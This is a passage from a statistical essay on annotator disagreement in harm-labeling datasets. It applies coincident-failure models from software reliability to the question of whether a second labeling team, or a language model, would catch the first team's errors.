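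The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. It averaged 5.4 on unanimous examples and was still 4.7 when the vote was three to two. People on both sides of a close vote were usually fairly sure of their answers. The DICES raters may have been similarly confident, because they ended up with an "unsure" verdict only 6% of the time but disagreed on more than a third of conversations. A developer who sends only the "unsure" items for review would miss most of the contested ones.

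### How item selection changes the figures

ChaosNLI also shows how much a dataset's figures depend on which items it includes. Except for the story examples, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The items from SNLI, one of the source datasets, had an average entropy of 0.80. In a pilot study of 100 SNLI items on which all five had agreed, the average was 0.31.

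The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the selected SNLI examples. Those 1,514 examples came from a set of about 10,000, so the changed labels amount to 3.8% of the full set. That share would be somewhat higher if relabeling the other examples also changed some labels, though those examples started with clearer majorities.

Choosing items by their disagreement also selects some that annotators disagreed on only by chance. In one SNLI example, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement says she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said this was definitely correct, but only seven of the 100 new ones did. If the true share is 7%, three or more people out of five would give that answer about three times in a thousand. A search for close votes among 10,000 examples will therefore find some items like this. The labels used to select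 an item as contested overstate how contested it is, so anyone measuring difficulty in a selected set should collect new labels for it.

To see how selection affects coincident errors, suppose a researcher looking for contested content changes the mix of the hypothetical 1,000-item batch to 500 easy items, 400 doubtful ones and 100 misleading ones. The difficulty of each kind stays the same.

| Items | Difficulty θ | Number in original batch | Expected shared errors | Number in selected batch | Expected shared errors |
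|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 900 | 0.36 | 500 | 0.2 |
| Doubtful | 0.30 | 80 | 7.2 | 400 | 36 |
| Misleading | 0.80 | 20 | 12.8 | 100 | 64 |
| All | | 1,000 | 20.4 | 1,000 | 100.2 |

Each team's error rate rises from 5.8% to 21%, and the rate of coincident errors rises from 2.0% to 10.0%. But the ratio of coincident errors to the number expected if the teams' errors were independent falls from 6.1 to 2.3.

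A simpler case shows why the ratio falls. Suppose teams make mistakes only on hard items, which are a share f of the batch and all have difficulty d. Both teams are wrong on a share f × d² of the items. Each team's overall error rate is f × d, so independence predicts f² × d², and the ratio of the actual share to the predicted one is 1/f. Coincident errors are ten times as common as independence predicts when one item in ten is hard, but only twice as common when half are. Adding hard items to a dataset makes coincident errors more frequent, but it also makes independence look like a better approximation than it would be in ordinary traffic.

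Several of the harm datasets contain far more contested items than a platform would normally see, and their creators selected them in different ways.

| Dataset | How the researchers chose the items | Can others reweight it to ordinary traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' comments | Half from the contested Perspective range of 0.5 to 0.8, and only 5% from the lowest tenth of the scale | Yes, if they know how a site's comments are spread over the scale |
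| Kennedy and colleagues' comments | Extra comments likely to be hateful or supportive, and fewer neutral or irrelevant ones | Yes, because every comment had some chance of selection |
| DICES-350 | Conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot, drawn evenly from those with safe and unsafe labels | No, because it has no ordinary conversations |
| Li and colleagues' prompts | Model-written prompts, with a target of 84% at levels 0.3 to 0.7 | No, because the prompts don't come from real traffic |

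Unlike the others, Kennedy and colleagues' method favors both ends of the scale over the middle. Comments that are plainly hateful or plainly supportive may be easier than average, so annotators could well disagree less on their dataset than on one that concentrates on borderline cases. DICES-350 isn't uniformly hard either, since experts rated more than 40% of its conversations as benign.

Reweighting makes each item represent all the similar items that the researchers left out. A comment with a one-in-1,000 chance of selection counts 1,000 times, and one with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. But most of the weight then falls on a small number of ordinary comments, so if two annotators make the same mistake on one of them, the estimated rate of coincident errors for the whole site can rise sharply.

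Reweighting Kumar and colleagues' pilot figures to match the content of a mostly harmless site raised average agreement from about 72% to 88%. If these percentages are the chance that two raters give the same verdict, an individual rater's minimum error rate is about 17% in the dataset and 6% on the site.

Applying DICES-350 to a chatbot service requires an outside assumption about ordinary conversations. Suppose that one conversation in 20 on the service is like those in DICES-350, and that raters mislabel each of the others with probability 0.02. With the crowd's most popular verdict as the reference for the DICES-350-like conversations, the mean error rate is 3.4%. Two raters are both wrong on about 0.6% of conversations, which is about five times the 0.12% expected if their errors were independent. In DICES-350, both are wrong far more often, on 11.6% of conversations, but that is only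 1.3 times the rate expected under independence. A developer who applied the ratio of 1.3 to this service would expect both raters to be wrong on 0.15% of conversations, a quarter of the 0.6% calculated above.

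## From individual annotators to team labels

The DICES-350 figures describe pairs of individual raters, but a developer who pays for a second team is buying final labels, which correspond to the programs in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Voting within a team removes some individual errors and makes others more likely, and the developer can calculate this effect from individual labels. The members of a team also share influences, such as their training, and the developer can learn very little about those from one team's labels.

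### Voting

Suppose a team has n members, with n odd, who label each item separately and go with the majority. If every member is a random draw from the population, the team mislabels an item of difficulty θ with probability

P(team wrong) = Σ C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of wrong votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n members. For a team of five, the sum is 10θ³(1 − θ)² + 5θ⁴(1 − θ) + θ⁵, with one term each for three, four and five wrong votes.

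Eckhardt and Lee derived this formula, averaged over all inputs, for a system of several programs that vote on the output. A five-person labeling team corresponds to one five-program system, so a developer with two teams has the equivalent of two such systems.

The table applies the formula to the hypothetical batch of 1,000 items, assuming that each team has five annotators and that each item's difficulty is its difficulty for an individual annotator.

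| Items | Difficulty for one annotator | Chance that a team of five is wrong | Expected errors by one team | Expected errors shared by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 80 doubtful | 0.30 | 0.16 | 13.05 | 2.13 |
| 20 misleading | 0.80 | 0.94 | 18.84 | 17.75 |
| 1,000 in all | 0.058 on average | 0.032 on average | 31.96 | 19.88 |

Replacing single annotators with teams of five that vote cuts the error rate from 5.8% to 3.2%, but the share of items that both sides mislabel barely changes, from 2.04% to 1.99%. On doubtful items, shared errors fall from 7.2 to 2.1, because the majority usually outvotes the one or two members who are wrong. On misleading items, they rise from 12.8 to 17.8, because most members tend to be wrong and outvote the rest. When one team mislabels an item, the other does too 62% of the time, up from 35% for single annotators.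 With 15 members per team, that figure would be 84%. Two extremely large teams would both mislabel the 20 misleading items and no others.

Extra votes may therefore not be worth the money for a developer who already plans to compare two sets of labels. With a flawless adjudicator, two single annotators leave 20.4 errors in the batch and need 2,000 labels and about 75 adjudications. Two teams of five leave 19.9 errors and need 10,000 labels and about 24 adjudications. The savings on adjudication cover the price of the extra labels only if one adjudication costs as much as about 150 labels.

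Eckhardt and Lee proved that adding votes never raises the error rate on an item with a difficulty below 0.5 and never lowers it on one above 0.5. The effects are symmetric, so five votes lower the error rate from 0.30 to 0.16 on one item and raise it from 0.70 to 0.84 on another. In one of their examples, all failures occur on inputs with a difficulty of 0.6, where five votes would raise the failure rate from 60% to 68%.

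Philosophers and economists have reached the same conclusion about juries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), as a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of problems that individuals usually get right, plus half the share that they get right exactly half the time. For the 1,000-item batch, that limit is 98%.

In DICES-350, voting might make shared errors more common. If the crowd split exactly 70–30 on every conversation and the expert sided with the minority on 34% of them, a single rater would be wrong on 44% of conversations and two raters would both be wrong on 23%, close to the earlier estimate of 25%. A team of five deciding by majority vote would be wrong less often than a single rater, on 39% of conversations, but two such teams would both be wrong on 26%, more often than two single raters.

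A developer who uses the population's majority label as the reference won't see this problem. In the 1,000-item batch, two teams of five would then seem to share errors on 0.22% of items instead of 1.99%.

Discussion can work better or worse than voting. If four members follow the most confident one, the team is no more accurate than a single annotator. But one member who recognizes a reclaimed slur can explain it to the rest. At a difficulty of 0.8, 67% of five-person teams include at least one member who would label the item correctly. If that member always persuaded the others, teams would mislabel 33% of the misleading items, compared with 94% under majority voting. Real discussions presumably fall in between, since a confident member with the wrong answer can be persuasive too.

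### Influences that a whole team shares

The voting formula assumes that team members' votes are conditionally independent, and keeping the members apart isn't enough to ensure this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who vote in secret don't influence one another, but their votes still have common causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and conditions such as noise or heat. The votes become independent only once we hold those causes fixed. Calculating with θ(x) holds fixed the causes that come with the item, such as an ambiguous phrase, but not those that come with the team, such as a training session or a supervisor's interpretation of a rule.

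Habits that annotators bring with them have a milder effect. They leave the average numbers of errors and shared errors unchanged, but make it harder to predict how many errors a particular pair of teams will share. Suppose all 80 doubtful items depend on the same question, which 30% of annotators always get wrong. A fixed team of five mislabels all 80 if it includes at least three of these annotators, and otherwise it mislabels none. Since 16% of teams include that many, the average number of errors on these items is still 13, and two teams still share 2.1 on average. But 97% of pairs share none of these errors and the other 3% share all 80.

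If the members instead take their answer from one supervisor, who has the same 30% chance of being wrong, a team of five is no more accurate than one person. Each team then makes an average of 24 errors on the doubtful items, and two teams with different supervisors have an average of 7.2 errors in common.

These errors may produce no disagreement within a team. Suppose that the guidelines allow two readings on 4% of items, and that each team settles on one reading during training and applies it consistently. Members of the same team then agree on these items. If half of all teams adopt the wrong reading, the average team mislabels 2% of all items, and two teams are both wrong, on average, on a quarter of the 4%, or 1% of all items. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.04%.

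The 1% is again an average over pairs of teams. If a single rule covers all the affected items, a quarter of pairs share errors on the full 4% and the rest share none. If the items fall under many separate rules, most pairs will share errors on close to 1%.

An adjudicator can also give a whole team the same error. Suppose two annotators label each item and a third person settles their disputes. On an item with a difficulty of 0.3, the annotators are both wrong 9% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. If the adjudicator misreads the relevant rule and settles every dispute the wrong way, the team's error rate on such items is 51%, compared with 9% if the adjudicator reads the rule correctly.

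If three in ten adjudicators misread the rule, two teams with separate adjudicators are both wrong on 4.7% of such items. Sharing one adjudicator to save money raises that to 8.4%, even if the two teams' annotators never communicate.

### Why one team's labels aren't enough

Suppose a developer checks one team's labels against a trusted reference and finds that its members were unanimously wrong on 2% of the items. Any of the following situations could produce that result.

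| Items that some teams misread | Share of teams that misread each one | Average team's error rate | Both of two teams wrong | Two teams disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 4% | Half | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | One in ten | 2% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

A second team would be useless in the first case and would catch nine in ten errors in the last, but the first team's labels don't show which case applies. Counting pairs of wrong labels within that team gives 2% in every case, because whenever one member is wrong, all the others are too.

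More sophisticated models of individual annotators have the same problem. If a developer fitted Chew and colleagues' basic measurement model to the labels from one team, a misreading shared by all its members would look like a property of the items.

Having the same people label the items again doesn't help much either. For *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), three members of one team labeled the same samples of toxic text twice, at least a week apart. Relabeling can expose careless mistakes, but not errors that come from misreading a rule the same way both times.

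The developer can detect the difference by having several teams label the same items and counting the pairs of teams that both mislabel an item, just as with pairs of annotators. Two teams may be enough if the errors come from many unrelated rules. If most of the errors come from a few rules, the developer needs more teams, because the result depends heavily on which ones took part.

Even without reference labels, a developer can look for team-level influences by comparing agreement within teams with agreement between them. Cross-replication reliability measures agreement between annotators from different teams. It should match the agreement within each team if team membership makes no difference. If it is clearly lower, the teams are probably applying different standards.

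### Tracking raters across items

Even when annotators aren't organized into teams, the same few people often label a whole batch of items. Homan and colleagues' simulations instead treated each item's ratings as unrelated to those of any other item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined what difference this makes in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They created artificial datasets by repeatedly drawing items and raters from real ones, then measured how many ratings a statistical test needed to detect that one simulated AI model matched human ratings better than another, whose answers they had partly scrambled.

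Every rater in DICES-350 rated every conversation, so the researchers could either draw new raters for each conversation or keep the same ones throughout. When they measured the average distance between a model's answers and the human ratings, 1,000 ratings were enough either way, but the best number of raters per conversation was 40 with new raters and 100, the most they tried, with the same ones. When they measured precision, 50,000 ratings were enough with new raters, but no number they tried was enough with the same ones.

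Raters labeled Kumar and colleagues' comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch and its raters together, the test needed two to five times as many ratings. The best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20 for average distance. With enough comments, it stayed at one for accuracy, which compares a model's most common answer with that of the human raters.

These multiples are rough. Pandita and colleagues tested only nine budget sizes, and they had to reuse the five real raters' answers to simulate more than five raters per comment. They were also comparing AI models, not studying shared errors, but their explanation should apply to both. Each group of raters adds its own variation to its batch, and a developer needs more groups to average this out, not just more ratings from the same people. The raters in Kumar and colleagues' batches had no common supervisor or training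 sessions, so the effect could well be larger in real labeling teams.

### Labelings repeated in different settings

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) came close to hiring five separate teams by randomly dividing 917 people among five versions of a task. They collected three labels per version for each of the same 3,000 tweets. All versions used the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and differed only in how the questions were arranged. One version showed both questions on a single screen. Two showed them on successive screens, in opposite orders. In the last two, annotators answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then answered the other for the same tweets.

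Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions appeared on a single screen, but 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech first. The share marked as offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Kern and colleagues couldn't determine why. Annotators who saw both questions together may have ticked only one box when both applied, for instance, and those who went through the tweets twice may have tired.

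The majority labels from different versions agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. If about 30% of the majority labels were "hate speech", two versions would disagree on 17% to 22% of the tweets, and their average error rate would be at least half that.

The layout of the questions probably explains only part of this disagreement. Kern and colleagues didn't run any version twice, and two groups of three people would often reach different majorities even if they saw identical screens. The study also chose its tweets using labels from earlier annotators, who had disagreed on nearly two thirds of them.

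The overall percentages are better evidence of a shared influence, because chance differences between votes largely cancel out over 9,000 labels. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* and found that the variance of these percentages was 13 to 15 times what the sampling of 3,000 tweets would explain. They also had seven language models label the same tweets. A model's answers agreed closely when it repeated the task with the same design (median kappa 0.91) but less closely across designs (median 0.76), a gap that repeating a single design would not have revealed.

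Some other repeated labelings show no such effect. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) reanalyzed nine tasks, none about harm, that researchers had run three to five times. In five of them, 15 people picked out the people, places or other concepts relevant to short news videos, in three rounds at least three months apart. Individuals agreed poorly, with alphas between 0.25 and 0.44, but the share of people who chose each concept hardly changed from one round to the next, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91.

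Averaging should produce roughly this result if the rounds differed only in who took part. The averages of two such groups of n raters should correlate at about nα / (1 + (n − 1)α), a standard formula from test theory. With 15 raters, this gives 0.83 for an alpha of 0.25 and 0.92 for an alpha of 0.44. The result therefore gives no sign of an influence that changed between rounds. However, some people may have taken part more than once, which would also make the rounds look alike.

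In another task, people rated how similar two words were. Agreement between raters from two recent rounds was 0.53, about the same as agreement within each round (0.57 and 0.50). Raters in the original round, almost 20 years earlier, agreed at 0.59 among themselves but only at 0.44 to 0.49 with the recent raters. For example, the rating for "Maradona" and "football" dropped from high to very low. The lower agreement may reflect the time that passed, though the original researchers also recruited their raters differently.

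The least stable results came from a task in which people named the emotions in about 1,000 short videos of faces. Inel and colleagues compared groups from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest with an international group, and found mostly weak correlations between their answers. But only two people per group rated each video, and at an alpha of 0.25 the formula gives a correlation of just 0.40 for groups that differ only by chance. Comparisons between individual raters, which avoid that problem, also showed differences between countries. Raters agreed well both within and between groups on only a few emotions.

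## Whether a second team finds the same items hard

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both teams come from the same population, so an item that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. A developer who recruits a second team in another country, or from a different group of people, hopes that the two teams will find different items hard. If they do, the second team can catch more of the first team's errors, even if it makes just as many of its own.

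### Separate difficulty functions

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They considered software teams whose manager makes them work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus did this for the A320's flight control software.

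For labeling, let θ_A(x) be the probability that a team from population A mislabels item x, and θ_B(x) the probability that a team from population B does. If the teams work separately, both mislabel x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over the item mix gives

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A θ_B] = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if items that are harder than average for A tend to be harder than average for B, and negative if they tend to be easier than average for B. When the two functions are identical, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which can't be negative.

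The table uses the same hypothetical batch of 1,000 items as before. In every row, team B finds 900 items easy (a difficulty of 0.02), 80 doubtful (0.30) and 20 misleading (0.80), so it mislabels 5.8% on average, just like team A. The rows differ only in which items fall into each group.

| Items that team B finds hard | Expected shared errors | Compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| The same as team A | 20.4 | 6.1 times as many |
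| The same 100, but A's 20 misleading items are doubtful for B, and 20 of A's doubtful items are misleading for B | 15.4 | 4.6 times |
| The same 80 doubtful items, but 20 misleading ones that A finds easy | 8.2 | 2.4 times |
| 100 items that A finds easy | 1.9 | 0.6 times |

In the second row, the teams have no misleading items in common, but the rate of shared errors falls only from 2.04% to 1.54%. Each team still has a 30% chance of mislabeling the items that the other finds hardest, and 60 items remain doubtful for both. The last row, where every item that is hard for one team is easy for the other, is the only one in which the teams share fewer errors than they would if their errors were independent.

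Such a result is possible but hard to rely on. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between two groups of programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. The correlation was negative in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in the programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. The same applies to harm labels, because both teams are likely to struggle with a comment that lacks context.

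A weaker result is more useful. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, multiplying it out and averaging gives

E[θ_A θ_B] = ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) − ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

A mixed pair therefore shares no more errors than the average for a pair of A teams and a pair of B teams, and any difference between the populations lowers the number below that average. But a mixed pair may still share more errors than two A teams if B is less accurate. Suppose team B mislabels each item in the batch with probability 0.4, independently of team A. The two teams then share errors on 2.32% of items, compared with 2.04% for two A teams.

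Mixing populations can also make majority votes less accurate. Suppose that sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and quotations each make up 1% of a batch. Annotators from one population always mislabel sarcasm and slurs, those from another always mislabel slurs and quotations, and those from a third always mislabel quotations and sarcasm. If three annotators come from the same population, their majority is wrong on 2% of the batch. If one comes from each population, each of these items gets two wrong votes, so the majority is wrong on 3%.

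This problem doesn't arise if a single dissenting label sends an item to an adjudicator. Littlewood and Miller proved that, under that arrangement, it is best to spread the places as evenly as possible over the available populations, other things being equal. With five annotators from three populations, a split of two, two and one would be better than three, one and one.

### Agreement between two groups

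Measuring the covariance directly would require reference labels and many annotators from each population. A more common approach is to compare how often annotators agree within a group and across groups. *Cross-replication Reliability* defines the cross-group figure as

κ_x = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement over all pairs of one annotator from each group who labeled the same item. The expected disagreement also pairs one annotator from each group, but takes their two labels from items chosen at random.

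For yes-or-no labels, this can be written in terms of harm shares. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the harm shares in the two groups, and both groups call the same overall proportion π of items harmful, then

κ_x = Cov(p_A, p_B) / (π(1−π))

Agreement within a group has the same form, with the variance of that group's harm share in place of the covariance. Dividing κ_x by the square root of the product of the two within-group agreements gives the normalized value. The π terms cancel, which leaves the correlation that the two groups' harm shares would have if each group had unlimited annotators. If the groups differ in how often they say "harmful", the normalized value only approximates this correlation.

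The paper tests these measures on the International Replication (IRep) dataset, which contains 3.9 million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest used the same platform and form to mark which of 30 emotions they saw, or to say they were unsure.

| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
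| Love | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.02, 0.13 | 0.11 | 2.15 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agreed about awe, but neither did raters within each city, so the low agreement between the cities is little evidence that they differ. For contentment, raters agreed fairly well with others in their own city but not at all with those in the other, as if the two groups had different ideas of what contentment looks like. The value for shame is impossible for a correlation because it comes from dividing by a figure close to zero, which turns a small sampling error into a large one.

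Two groups that are alike on one question can be unrelated on another. When the paper counted "unsure" as a label, the normalized value was below 0.5 for only one of the 31 labels between Mexico City and Budapest, for eight between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and for 16 between Kuala Lumpur and Budapest.

Studies of harm labels also need to compare agreement across groups with agreement inside each group. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports low agreement across demographic groups on the AI-generated images that Rastogi and colleagues collected. Taken alone, low agreement across groups could mean that the groups have different standards, or that members of the same group disagree just as much with one another.

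### From harm shares to shared errors

Like kappa, a high correlation between two groups' harm shares may mostly reflect both groups' ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones, so it doesn't show that they make the same errors.

In the earlier comparison of two half-harmful batches, annotators mislabeled 10% of the items in each, but two of them shared errors on 1% of one batch and 5% of the other. Two groups that found the same items equally hard would have a normalized value of 1 in both batches. If each group were evenly split on a different fifth of the items and made no errors on the rest, the normalized value would be 0.75 and the two groups would share no errors.

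The disagreement rate is a more direct guide. Let D_AB be the probability that one annotator from each group gives the same item different labels. With two possible labels and a separate error rate for each group, the earlier formula for shared errors becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = (μ_A + μ_B − D_AB) / 2

In the second row of the table of 1,000 items, the teams disagree on about 85 items instead of 75 and share five fewer errors.

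The same formula applies to two annotators from group A, who disagree at a rate D_A, and to two from group B, who disagree at a rate D_B. Comparing the mixed pair with the average of those two pairs makes the error rates cancel:

reduction in shared errors = ½ [D_AB − ½(D_A + D_B)]

A developer can therefore estimate without reference labels how much mixing the groups helps. Reference labels are needed only to find out how many shared errors remain, or whether one group is more accurate than the other.

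The normalized value can be misleading here, because a difference on a few items hardly changes it when most items are clear-cut. Suppose the 20 misleading items in the 1,000-item batch are harmless uses of a reclaimed slur, which group A mislabels with probability 0.80 and group B with probability 0.05. The groups find all the other items equally hard, and half of those other items are harmful. The normalized value is then 0.97, close to perfect similarity, even though a pair with one annotator from each group would share errors on 0.84% of items, compared with 2.04% for a pair from group A.

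### Men and women in DICES-350

Prabhakaran and colleagues developed GRASP (Group Associations in Perspectives) to find out which demographic groups have distinctive views on a labeling task. For each group, they divide the agreement among its members by the agreement between its members and everyone else to get a group association index. An index above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

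Prabhakaran and colleagues test each result by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculating. If the real figure is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, the group probably differs from a random selection of raters. This method accounts for the correlation among one person's ratings. Because they ran many tests, they also report which results remain significant after a correction for false positives.

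In DICES-350, agreement was 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women and 0.175 between men and women. The normalized agreement between the two groups is 0.175 / √(0.187 × 0.160) = 1.01, so the share of men who label an item harmful correlates almost perfectly with the share of women who do.

The problem with the reclaimed slurs is a reason to check the disagreement rates as well. If both men and women call a third of conversations unsafe, agreement of 0.187 between men means that two men disagree on 36.1% of them. Two women disagree on 37.3%, and a man and a woman on 36.7%, which is the average of the other two rates. Dividing the raters by gender would therefore barely reduce shared errors.

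Averages over a whole dataset can hide opposite effects. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) point out that men might be stricter about one conversation and women about another. Cross-replication reliability avoids this problem because it compares labels item by item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used a different measure, based on whether an item's ratings form separate peaks, and applied it to the DICES questions about bias. They too found no significant effect of gender in DICES-350. In the larger part of DICES, they found a significant but tiny effect of 0.028 for men and −0.025 for women, on a scale from −1 to 1.

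Prabhakaran and colleagues found stronger results when they grouped annotators by both race and gender. The table lists the five combinations with a significant index, though only the index for White men remained significant after the correction. The last column is an estimate that uses 0.17 as the level of agreement among everyone else.

| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Group association index | Normalized value |
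|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 1.20 |

The index and the normalized value measure different things. Latine women and Black women had a high index because they were unusually consistent with one another, but they also agreed with outsiders more than most raters did. Their normalized values don't suggest that they found different conversations hard. Asian women agreed so little among themselves that their normalized value, like the one for shame, can't be a true correlation.

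White men are the only group in the table with a normalized value clearly below 1. They also chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for all raters. If a quarter of their verdicts were "unsafe", two White men would disagree on about 29.3% of conversations, two other raters on 36.9%, and a White man and another rater on 34.5%. By the formula above, mixing the groups would reduce shared errors by about 0.7 percentage points. This reduction is small compared with the earlier estimates for DICES-350, in which two raters shared errors on 11.6% of conversations when the crowd's verdict was the reference and 25% when the expert's was.

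Even that reduction is relative to the average of the two unmixed pairs. The experts were usually stricter than the crowd, so a lenient second team would probably make more errors of its own when judged against the experts' labels. Nine people are also too few to represent White men in general, and replacing two or three of them could change the result considerably.

### Eight world regions

The D3 dataset has raters from a wider range of backgrounds. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited its 4,309 raters from 21 countries across eight regions, with at least 500 from each region. All of them said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated about 35 comments, plus five plainly inoffensive ones as an attention check. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

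Half of the comments in D3 had tended to divide earlier annotators. Another 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the rest expressed moral sentiments. Regional majorities differed most on the comments that mentioned social groups, so D3 probably contains more regional disagreement than ordinary traffic.

Gender again made almost no difference to agreement. In GRASP's results for D3, it was 0.110 among women, 0.105 among men and about 0.107 between the two groups, which gives a normalized value of 1.00.

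Region mattered more. Agreement within a region ranged from 0.087 in the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 0.143 in North America. It averaged 0.124 across the eight regions, compared with 0.105 between people from different regions. The typical correlation between two regions' harm shares is therefore about 0.85.

This difference still has only a small effect on shared errors. If the regions call comments offensive equally often, pairing annotators from two regions reduces shared errors by about 0.2 percentage points when one rating in ten is "offensive" and by 0.5 points when half are. The regions were not equally strict, which would increase the reduction. For instance, a gap of ten percentage points between two regions' rates would add another 0.5 points.

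Language may explain part of the low agreement. Raters could answer that they didn't understand a comment, and the researchers excluded those answers. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6% of the time, but raters in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa gave it only 2% of the time. If some raters guessed instead of saying they didn't understand, their guesses would lower agreement both within and between regions. The normalized value corrects for this, because random guesses lower both parts of the ratio equally.

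Davani and colleagues also list comments on which regional majorities conflicted. One complains about transgender athletes and blames feminism. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, and most in the other four regions did not. A search through thousands of contested comments is bound to turn up examples like this one, whether or not the regions differ. If half the people in every region found a comment offensive, majorities of three raters per region would split four regions to four about 27% of the time.

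Smaller groups produced more extreme figures. People over 50 in the Sinosphere had an index of 2.23, and their normalized value is about 0.50 if agreement among everyone else was 0.11. For people aged 30 to 50 in the same region, the same calculation gives 1.36, which is impossible. The older group's 104 members supplied less than one rating per comment between them, so few comments had two ratings from that group. The 41 people in the "other" gender category had an index of 2.17, based on even fewer ratings. The permutation test can show that such a group differs from a random selection of raters, but not precisely by how much.

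### Recruiting a second team elsewhere

These results suggest that dividing annotators by gender will achieve little when they answer the same question on the same platform. Recruiting in another region seems somewhat more promising. A specialized group could still help a great deal with one kind of content, such as reclaimed slurs, even if it has little effect on agreement over a whole dataset.

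The results are much weaker evidence about a second company with its own guidelines, training and software. All the DICES-350 raters lived in the United States and answered the same 16 questions, and the researchers combined each person's answers by the same rule. The D3 raters all came from one online panel and used the same five-point scale. Both studies changed the raters and kept nearly everything else the same, but Kern and colleagues found that just rearranging the questions on the screen could change the labels.

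These comparisons also don't reveal errors caused by the shared question. Under the DICES-350 rule, one "yes" makes a conversation unsafe. If that rule leads men and women to label the same harmless conversations as unsafe, their harm shares rise together and the normalized value stays close to 1. A different question might have prevented those errors in both groups.

*When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the Littlewood–Miller model to influences that two teams share, such as a specification or a correction to it. When the shared influence could turn out in more than one way, the probability that both teams fail on a particular item is the product of their separate difficulties plus the covariance that the shared influence creates.

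For example, suppose a developer writes one set of guidelines for two teams, and the wording of a rule is equally likely to be clear or vague. Each team has a 10% chance of mislabeling an item under that rule if the wording is clear and a 50% chance if it is vague, or 30% overall. If the two teams' guidelines were written separately, both teams would be wrong 9% of the time. With shared guidelines, both are wrong 13% of the time, the average of 1% and 25%.

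Keeping the teams apart isn't always best, though. If the developer notices that the rule is vague and sends both teams a clear version, they will both be wrong only 1% of the time. Salako and Strigini describe this as a trade-off, because a correction removes a common cause of errors but can also spread one person's misunderstanding to everybody.

A trial with the actual candidates avoids much of this guesswork. Suppose the current team mislabels 5% of a common sample when checked against a reference. The first candidate team also mislabels 5% and disagrees with the current team on 8% of the items, so the two teams share errors on 1%. The second candidate has the same error rate but disagrees with the current team on 9%, so they share errors on only 0.5%. The third mislabels 8% and disagrees with the current team on 11%, so they share errors on 1%, the same as with the first candidate despite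 the extra disagreements.

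## Language models as a second labeling team

A developer could use a language model as the second team instead of recruiting more people. The model doesn't see the first team's answers, but it was trained on human writing and may misjudge the same sarcastic or ambiguous comments. Its value as a second team depends, by the covariance formula, on whether the items that are hard for it are also hard for people.

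### Do models err where people disagree?

In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (2025), Lu, Ma and colleagues gave twelve models 10,753 tweets that five trained annotators had each labeled as offensive or not. They used the majority label as the reference. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the twelve.

| Annotators' votes | Tweets | GPT-4o agreed with the majority | GPT-4o's errors |
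|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,535 | 94% | 274 |
| 4–1 | 3,156 | 81% | 610 |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 60% | 1,228 |

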